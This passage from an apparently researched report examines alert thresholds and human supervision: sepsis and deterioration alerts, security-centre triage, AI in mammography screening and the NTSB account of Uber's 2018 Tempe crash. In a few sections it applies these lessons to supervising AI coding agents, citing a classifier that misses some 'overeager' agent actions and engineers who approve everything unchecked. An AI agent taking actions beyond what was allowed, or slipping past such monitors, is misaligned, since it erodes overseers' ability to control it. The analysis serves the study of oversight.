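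Evidence on habituation is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each, far longer than any of the laboratory sessions, and only one showed an early peak and then a decline. That one was for flu vaccination, and the decline may have occurred because more patients have already had the vaccine by late in the season. However, these clinicians were already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped noticing the format before the new ones appeared. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

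Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it to do something else. The New York reminders usually appeared at that moment.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the threshold for an alert. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the first version, which Epic released in 2018.

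In 2021, a University of Michigan team published an outside test of Epic's sepsis prediction model, using 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The hospital used a threshold score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model flagged 18% of patients and caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

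Even these figures overstate how much the alerts could have helped. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but doctors had already given all but 183 of them timely antibiotics. A hospital acting on the alerts would have had to examine 38 flagged patients to find one of those 183.

Epic objected that the threshold was too low. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it argued that a score of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher threshold with fewer false alarms would suit ward doctors and nurses. Epic also counted the 183 patients as a success, since doctors might otherwise have missed them. Different staff do need different thresholds, but a higher one could only have added to the two thirds of cases that the model already missed. The deeper problem, which no threshold can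 fix, was that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it only 63% of the time.

Epic had reported a ranking score of 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap came from disagreement about what the model should predict. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which are a poor guide to when it began. The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. When researchers gave the model only data from before any tests or treatment, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

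In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 visits and stays in four American health systems. For each health system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score. The share of patients flagged and the figures in the last column are approximations derived from their results.

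| Health system | Threshold | Patients flagged | Precision | Sepsis cases with no usable score | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 19% | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 15% | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 37 | 8% | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had a precision of only 7% to 14% at the same 60%. But different hospitals need different thresholds. Michigan would miss more of its sepsis patients if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would receive many more false alarms at Michigan's 14. The model did worst in the two systems made up only of large specialist hospitals, whose patients are sicker and more often develop sepsis after admission.

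The patients with no usable score met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before the hospital had a blood count. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that first hour when there is no blood count. Doctors may well recognise sepsis in many of these patients without help, but the model can't be credited with detecting it.

Precision also depends on what counts as one alert. The table counts each patient once, however many times the score crosses the threshold. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, precision fell to 3–5%. Staff would have had to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came before sepsis.

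Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap at three hospitals near Boston. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, precision was 14.5% per patient and 4% per prediction. That is about six false alerts for each true one when counted by patient, and 24 when counted by prediction. A hospital that plans for six will overwhelm its staff if the software sends them every alert.

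Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives. Both defined sepsis partly by what doctors ordered, including antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would count as not having it, although an alert should help that patient most. Staff in the four health systems could see the alerts, which might have prompted some of the orders that then made the alerts look correct. The Boston hospitals ran the model without showing anyone its scores, so the alerts can't have prompted orders there, and precision per patient was at the low end of the range.

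### CHARTwatch and a threshold that clinicians chose

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto set the alert threshold for its CHARTwatch system based on how many false alarms staff would accept. The system predicts which patients on the general medical ward will die or need intensive care. Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) report in *From compute to care* that clinicians asked for no more than about two false alerts for each true one. The developers then chose a threshold at which 40% of alerts were true when tested on past patients. They also counted an alert as true if the patient was moved to closer observation or palliative care.

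In use, precision was 27%, or nearly three false alerts for each true one. Models commonly do worse on new patients than on those used to set their thresholds, so a hospital with a firm limit on false alarms should leave some margin. Staff still received only 2.6 alerts a day for about 84 patients, or about one per 32 patients, and on one day in ten received none. A deterioration alert described in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) had nearly the same daily volume, one per 35 patients, and caught 49% of cases.

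CHARTwatch gave 56% of the patients who died or needed intensive care a high-risk rating at some point. Nearly all the others had a medium-risk rating, which doctors could see in the software they used to hand over patients. The hospital in effect had two thresholds. Patients above the upper one triggered a page to the doctor's phone, and those between the two got a label on a list.

An alert also started a set routine, which included measuring the patient's vital signs every four hours. Staff did this after 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% about a year later. If they had been tiring of the alerts, the figure should have fallen. New staff received training on the system throughout, which could have hidden some fatigue, but the result is encouraging for a system whose alerts were mostly false.

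CHARTwatch is also one of the few alert systems with published results on deaths. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) compared patients before and after its introduction, leaving out those in palliative care. The share who died in hospital fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death was 26% lower, with a plausible range from 45% lower to no change. This reduction corresponds to about 20 fewer deaths among 4,023 patients.

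Deaths also fell slightly, from 2.1% to 1.9%, on three other kinds of ward that didn't have the system. When Verma and colleagues subtracted that trend, the estimated reduction was 21%, with a plausible range from a 50% reduction to a 24% increase. The University of Toronto's headline, *AI tool reduces risk of unexpected hospital deaths by 26 per cent*, is therefore too confident. The SGEM (2024), a podcast about emergency medicine research, points out that different outcomes for seven patients would have made the 26% statistically insignificant. It also notes that four of the researchers had invented CHARTwatch and might gain a stake in the company that bought it.

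The patients may have differed between the two periods. By the University of Toronto's counts, 17% of patients before CHARTwatch was introduced would have crossed the high-risk threshold, compared with 12% afterwards. Better care might explain part of that drop, but the later patients may have been less ill, and statistical adjustment can only correct for differences that the hospital recorded. The choice of outcome, deaths outside palliative care, is also a problem because CHARTwatch sent the palliative care team a daily list of new high-risk patients. If more dying patients moved to palliative care as a result, which may have been good for them, deaths outside palliative care would fall even if nobody lived longer.

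Even if CHARTwatch saved lives, the study can't show that the small number of alerts was the reason, because the hospital also used the scores to assign its most experienced nurses to the sickest patients. To isolate the effect of the threshold, researchers would have to run the same system at two thresholds on similar wards.

### Security teams

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its detection software applies hundreds or thousands of rules to billions of events a day, and practitioners report hundreds or thousands of alerts per shift. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on sorting these alerts. It cites measurements from one organisation where about 0.01% of daily alerts had any link to a real attack.

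A team that received a thousand such alerts a shift would see a real one about every ten shifts. This precision is less than a thousandth of the sepsis model's at its worst hospital. Even a filter that removed 99% of the harmless alerts and none of the real ones would leave about a hundred false alerts for each real one. However, the figure comes from a single organisation, and alerts from any undiscovered attack would have been counted as harmless.

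Analysts cope by writing rules that suppress whole types of alert, skimming for alerts their tools label severe, and relying on the severity scores instead of investigating. These habits resemble those of Claude Code users who allow every Python command in advance. They are more dangerous in security work because an attacker, unlike a patient's heart, can adapt to them. An attacker who knows that analysts read only severe alerts can try to set off only minor ones.

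Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue by the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the false-positive rate and the decline in analysts' accuracy during a shift. The decline in accuracy would be the most useful for choosing a threshold, because Turan had to assume this curve. Ndichu and colleagues' evidence for the decline comes from analysts' accounts of their own work.

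Many studies have examined AI triage, in which a program filters, ranks or groups alerts before an analyst sees them, but few of them involved working security teams. Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 studies by quality of evidence and put only a few in the top group, for systems tested in real operations. One of these is a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot, which they class as vendor evidence. Studies of programs that combine related alerts into one incident rely overwhelmingly on public test data or simulated attacks. So there is good evidence that AI can sort recorded alerts, but little that analysts who use it catch more intruders.

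A filter can shorten the alert queue by discarding real alerts, so a shorter queue alone does not show that triage works. Ndichu and colleagues recommend reporting how much a filter shortens the queue at a fixed miss rate and testing it on alerts newer than its training data. If one alert in 10,000 is real, a team would need about a million alerts to obtain 100 real ones.

### Ways to reduce alerts

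The simplest remedy is to delete alerts that nobody needs. Ancker and colleagues cite a study at a children's hospital in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug warnings. The share of warnings they accepted doubled from 7% to 14%, but this doesn't prove that they became more attentive. If they accepted seven warnings in every hundred, and the hospital removed fifty that they always overrode, they would then accept seven in fifty, or 14%, without changing their behaviour. The change would still have saved them time. Ancker and colleagues report the study's result for overrides, not for harm to patients.

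Removing repeats of drug warnings that clinicians have already overridden looks promising, because clinicians accepted only about one in a thousand of them. But they accepted about 12% of repeats of reminders they had dismissed, perhaps because some patients who had refused a vaccine, for example, later agreed to it. A clinic could show such a reminder again after a few months instead of at every visit. Ancker and colleagues didn't test either change.

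Delaying alarms until a problem has lasted for a set time can remove many of them. In the cardiac unit that Drew and colleagues studied, the monitors raised 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart's electrical signal that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. The change must last at least a minute to count as a sign of this, so a one-minute delay would have removed the 91% of alarms that ended sooner. For ventricular tachycardia, a 30-second delay would have removed 156 of the 168 true alarms and kept the alarms for all 12 emergencies, but staff would have learned of each emergency 30 seconds later. These figures are calculated from past records, and nobody measured how the delays would affect patients.

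Muting further alerts about the same patient can hide a timely warning. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing the sepsis model for eight hours after each alert would greatly reduce the number of alerts, although most of the remaining ones would still be false. In the Boston data, Tuttle and colleagues found that the same rule lowered the model's ranking score from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and muting then hid the later, timely alert. St. Michael's muted its pages for 48 hours but kept the patient's risk level on the doctors' and nurses' lists, so staff who checked could still see that the patient was high-risk. Neither sepsis study measured harm from muting.

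Hospitals can also grade alarms by severity, as the San Francisco hospital already did. Its monitors used a continuous sound for ventricular fibrillation, asystole and ventricular tachycardia, and one or two beeps for lesser problems. Staff had to silence the most serious alarms by hand, so these were the monitor alarms most like an alert that blocks work. Only 18% of the 4,811 alarms in the top grade were true. Keeping the continuous sound for ventricular fibrillation and asystole alone would have cut the top-grade alarms to 950 and raised precision to 39%, but the 12 emergencies from ventricular tachycardia would have had a quieter alarm.

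The manufacturer set accelerated ventricular rhythm to trigger a silent message, but the hospital had changed this to two beeps. None of the 4,361 alarms for this rhythm accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest, and guidelines recommend no treatment for the condition. As far as these records can show, going back to the silent message would have been safe, but it would have removed only about 1% of the audible alarms.

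*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, lists severity grades for prescribing warnings, a written reason for overriding the most serious ones, and software that learns which ones a doctor ignores. Each measure has proved workable in studies at single hospitals, but that doesn't show that it reduces harm. Software that suppresses the warnings a doctor usually ignores has the weakness that Salerno and colleagues identified in coding agents, because it can't distinguish a doctor's considered judgment from a habit of dismissing everything.

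A warning that blocks a prescription needs much higher precision than one a doctor can dismiss, because a false block can delay a drug the patient needs. Doctors in the New York clinics accepted fewer than 1% of warnings, so blocking on every warning would have stopped more than a hundred prescriptions they chose to keep for each one they were willing to change.

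## Field studies of AI thresholds in breast cancer screening

Breast screening provides the outcome data that most hospital alert records lack. Biopsies confirm the cancers that radiologists find, and registries record many of those they miss. In two large studies, one in Germany and one in Sweden, AI scores determined how much attention radiologists gave each scan.

### Two thresholds in a German screening programme

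In Germany's programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 12 sites that added AI software from the Berlin company Vara. The software scores how suspicious each mammogram looks and applies two thresholds.

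| Score | What the radiologist sees | Share of scans read with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | A "normal" label before reading | 59% |
| Between the thresholds | Nothing | 39% |
| Above the upper threshold | A warning, but only after calling the scan normal | 1.5% |

The warning marks the suspicious area and asks the radiologist to reconsider. She can accept or reject it.

The radiologist actively supervises the "normal" label, because she still has to read the scan and submit the report. The AI proposes nothing for scans with intermediate scores, so there is no AI decision to supervise. The warning reverses the roles, as in prescribing software, because the AI passively supervises the radiologist and steps in only when her verdict conflicts with a high score. She keeps active control over the result, since the warning has no effect unless she accepts it.

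### How the thresholds were set

The design comes from Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), who called it "decision referral" in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. They used 1.2 million past mammography examinations from eight German sites. They tried different pairs of thresholds on part of the data to find the pair that detected the most cancers without raising more false alarms than radiologists did.

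The developers set the lower threshold so that 97% of the cancers scored above it and at most 3% would get the "normal" label. They set the upper threshold so that 98% of the healthy women scored below it. They then used other data to simulate a radiologist working with the AI. The simulation used the AI's verdict for scans that scored below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and the radiologist's original verdict for the rest. The table shows results from two sites whose scans they had not used to build the system.

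| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Scans correctly labelled normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone, one threshold | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Both, thresholds at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, thresholds at 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, thresholds at 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI performed worse than a radiologist when it had to judge every scan, but at the chosen threshold the two together performed better than either alone. The AI's very high and very low scores were more reliable than its intermediate ones, so it helped to have a radiologist read the scans with intermediate scores.

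The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every label and every warning. It also included only cancers that at least one of the two original readers had found, so it couldn't show whether the AI would catch cancers both had missed. Leibig and colleagues wanted radiologists to see warnings only after their own reading, so that the warnings wouldn't bias it. For PRAIM, the developers calibrated the thresholds to label about 60% of scans normal and to trigger a warning on 1.5%.

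### What happened in PRAIM

Between July 2021 and February 2023, 463,094 women attended screening at the 12 sites, and at least one radiologist used the AI software for 260,739 of them. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (plausible range 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

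More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm, so finding them can lead to needless treatment.

| Stage | Scans |
|---|---|
| Scored above the upper threshold | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called the scan normal and saw the warning | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 |
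| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the warnings they saw. About one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and these 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, because a second radiologist also read each scan and could have flagged some of them. The researchers planned to follow the women for two to three years to learn how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings had been right.

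### Radiologists who chose when to use the AI

In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, rather than being assigned at random, and its worklist showed them the "normal" labels before they chose. Some read the scans labelled "normal" in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, so suspicious scans were more common in the comparison group. They switched because the AI software at first lacked a useful zoom function and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same program.

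Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. They weighted the data so that both groups had the same mix of radiologists and of labelled and unlabelled scans. In the unadjusted data, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a much smaller difference than after adjustment. They also recalled 16% more women with AI, so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment.

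The adjustment accounts for whether a scan had the "normal" label, but two unlabelled scans can look very different, and a radiologist might have preferred her usual program for the worse-looking one. Eisemann and colleagues ran a check in which the AI should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the plausible range was from a 9.9% decrease to an 11.6% increase, so the check can't rule out a bias large enough to explain much of the result. Vara employed some of the researchers.

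### A randomised trial in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the AI system, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also flagged roughly the top 1% as extra-high risk.

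Every scan therefore remained under active supervision, and the threshold determined whether it got a second reader. Only 7% of scans scored 10. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other group, a reduction of 44%. The size of the reduction depends on where the hospitals set the threshold, as *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes about such systems. Giving two readers to the highest-scoring 20% of scans would have reduced readings by about 38%.

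With fewer readings, radiologists found more cancers (338 compared with 262), and false alarms hardly changed (772 compared with 765). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which also include interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed between screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they include cancers that screening missed.

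| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

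The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if none of them would have caused symptoms in the next two years. If the AI group had found its 76 extra cancers but still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement did not depend on a reduction in interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers may still have been worth finding early, since 53 of them were invasive and the number of low-grade in situ cancers did not increase.

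The trial tested the whole arrangement together, so it can't isolate the effect of the threshold. Radiologists saw the risk score before reading, and were told to switch on marks around suspicious areas only at the end. Hernström and colleagues hoped the scores would create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists less likely to recall low-risk women or to overlook cancer in high-risk ones. Radiologists were also told to recall every woman flagged as extra-high risk unless the finding was obviously harmless. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they did not simply follow the AI.

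Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women in the trial and 29% higher in the whole group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain grew because radiologists learned to use the system and came to trust it as test results confirmed its findings, although chance could also explain the change.

### Whether a "normal" label makes readers careless

Laboratory experiments suggest that wrong AI results can mislead radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. On those 12, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, an experiment with chest X-rays, tested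 a situation closer to a false "normal" label. Radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers as they judged 60 cases without AI and the same cases with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also fixed their gaze on fewer points, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. That 6% reduction seems too small to explain the lost sensitivity by itself, so readers may have looked at some of the cancers and judged them harmless.

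A general reluctance to recall women may have contributed. The readers raised fewer false alarms with AI than without it on healthy women's scans that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, although following the AI should have produced more. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a similar shift among three radiologists reading 758 scans, half of them from women with cancer. With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Of the 174 readings that changed, 168 went from suspicious to normal, and about two thirds of those changes were correct.

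In a 2025 eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists, readers were more accurate with AI and spent more time looking at real lesions, according to RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they also spent less time on the rest of the breast. This makes reading more efficient when the AI marks the right place, but it increases the danger if the AI misses a lesion or marks the wrong place.

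The experiments measure how much a wrong AI result harms a reader's judgment, but they contain far more wrong results than a screening programme would. In the British study, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested the same kind of labels on ordinary screening data. When the system labelled 70% of scans normal, those scans included 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found. Even if the label made radiologists miss nearly half of those, as in the British study, they would miss less than 1% of the cancers they now find.

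PRAIM allows a rough check on this, because the software computed the label for every scan, including those that radiologists read without AI.

| Scans labelled normal | Read with AI | Read without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

If radiologists using AI had found cancers in the labelled scans at the other group's rate, they would have found about 36 instead of 20. The difference may reflect careless reading, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain it. They also sent just as large a share of these scans to a consensus conference, which careless readers would be unlikely to do. Radiologists who noticed something suspicious on a labelled scan may have switched programs before reporting it, which would have moved the cancer into the other group.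 Even if radiologists using AI did miss 16 cancers, the warnings led to many more diagnoses.

Radiologists read the labelled scans faster, with a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for scans with neither a label nor a warning. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because a scan with nothing suspicious should take less time to read. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times without AI, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the label.

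They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the labelled scans. Radiologists would have missed the 20 cancers, but detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Finding each of those cancers took two readings of about 7,700 scans, or roughly 170 hours at the average of 39 seconds a reading. A screening programme might reasonably decide that radiologists could use that time better elsewhere, but it would give up any chance of finding the cancers in those scans that radiologists currently miss. In the million-scan test, when the system labelled 70% of scans "normal", those scans included more than a third of interval cancers, though many of those cancers may not have been visible at the time.

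### Why radiologists listened to the warnings

PRAIM's 48% acceptance rate is high for a clinical alert. Clinicians in the New York clinics accepted fewer than 1% of their drug warnings. Precision doesn't fully explain the difference, since only about 9% of PRAIM warnings led to a cancer diagnosis, although that was well above the 0.6% rate across all scans in the AI group.

Removing normal scans from a reader's list has a much smaller effect on the chance that a scan shows cancer, so readers would still be searching for something rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), calculated that removing half of the scans in a typical North American programme would only double the share of remaining scans with cancer, from 0.4% to 0.8%.

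The warnings were also rare. The 110 radiologists who used the AI each saw about one a month on average over 20 months. The software held back another 1,726 because the radiologist had already found the scan suspicious, so it warned radiologists only about scans they had not considered suspicious. Many of the sepsis alerts at Michigan, by contrast, concerned patients whom doctors were already treating.

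Acting on a warning was easy, too. The radiologist had just formed her own opinion of the scan, which was still on the screen, and the warning showed where to look. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends that readers form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, because this protects them from anchoring on it. If the radiologist accepted the warning, the case went to colleagues, who decided against recall about half of the time, so she could act on a doubt without immediately calling a healthy woman back for tests.

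PRAIM didn't vary any of these features separately, so its results can't be used to tell which mattered most. Radiologists who disliked the warnings could use another program, which probably raised the acceptance rate. Late warnings don't guarantee a benefit. Pesapane notes that American clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection, but studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected improvement.

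### What would change with AI agents

A company could copy PRAIM's late warning by having a classifier warn an engineer after they click "allow" but before the command runs. If 20 of 10,000 weekly actions were dangerous and the classifier had the error rates of Anthropic's two-stage classifier, an engineer who approved everything would get about 57 warnings a week, about 17 of them for dangerous actions. A larger share of these warnings would be correct than in PRAIM, but the engineer would get them more than 200 times as often as the average radiologist did.

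A wrong "normal" label would also do more damage. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions, while 1.8% of radiologist-detected cancers got the "normal" label in the million-scan test. If an engineer who would otherwise have caught the missed actions overlooked nearly half of them because the classifier hadn't flagged them, about 8% of all real overeager actions would get through.

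Supervising AI in screening has other advantages over supervising agents. The radiologists in these studies were specialists reading standard images, and most of those in MASAI read more than 5,000 examinations a year. They soon learned from further tests whether a recalled woman had cancer. Radiologists can also hold a scan for a consensus conference, whereas pausing an agent delays a task that its user wants finished.

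The late warnings in PRAIM were also rare because radiologists had already read every scan and found many of the suspicious ones themselves. To reproduce this, the engineer would have to review all 10,000 actions before seeing the classifier's output. At two minutes each, that would take about 333 hours a week.

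## Accident investigations

An accident investigation can show how a threshold, a person's inattention and an employer's decisions combined to cause a single failure.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software did all the driving on a route that Uber had mapped in advance. The operator, an employee in the driver's seat, had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so this was passive supervision. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table gives the main events from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

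| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
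| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, detects an emergency and starts a one-second delay | Still looking down |
| 1 | Delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | – | Turns the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman.

The software detected the woman early enough but failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to look out for them and operators encountered them on the route.

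The changing labels were a sign that the software was unreliable in this situation, much as disagreement between repeated labels was in Yan's tool classifier. The label had changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact. An alert triggered by such changes could have given the operator about four seconds of warning, but the investigation doesn't show how often it would have sounded for harmless objects.

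### The one-second delay

Uber's engineers worried that the software would detect hazards that weren't there and make the car brake or swerve violently, so they limited how hard it could brake. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than that limit allowed, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take control during that second, but the software did not alert her when it began.

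After the delay, the car braked up to its limit if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe. The most urgent cases therefore depended entirely on the operator, who was alerted only after the delay had cut her time to react by a second. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, after she had looked up.

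Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35, by a rough calculation from the software's braking limits. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, and the collision was 1.2 seconds away. With the limits removed too, the car could have stopped in about 21 metres at the braking rate that police measured on that road, and it had about 22 metres left. Allowing for the time brakes take to build up, it would have stopped just short of the woman or hit her at low speed.

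The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre could be technically reasonable in an experimental system. It objected to combining this delay with a rule that the system must not brake to make a crash less severe, and to relying on so few other safeguards.

Uber had also switched off one of those safeguards. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and its brakes had no way to prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its brakes would have started 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but a British research organisation that recreated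 the crash on a test track with a dummy also found that the car either avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

Uber restarted testing in December 2018 with Volvo's systems switched on and the delay removed, and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before, so this doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at the higher speed.

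### An operator nobody was checking

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

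Alert fatigue can't explain the crash, since the software didn't alert the operator to the woman until it was too late. About 19 minutes before the crash, the operator had responded quickly to another alert, taking control three seconds after the software signalled that it was disengaging. The investigators also found no evidence that she was short of sleep.

The investigators attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency, the reduced checking that psychologists had found in people supervising reliable machines. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. This explanation fits the timing better than a decline in vigilance during the shift, because the show she was watching was already playing before the car reached a public road. But the investigators could not observe how her habits had developed, and someone can also watch a show at work because she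 expects not to get caught.

She had good reason to expect that, because although Uber had a camera pointing at every operator, supervisors rarely watched the recordings and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017. Uber knew that some operators used their phones while supervising the software, because reviews of other operators' recordings had identified 18 who broke the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The company dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine.

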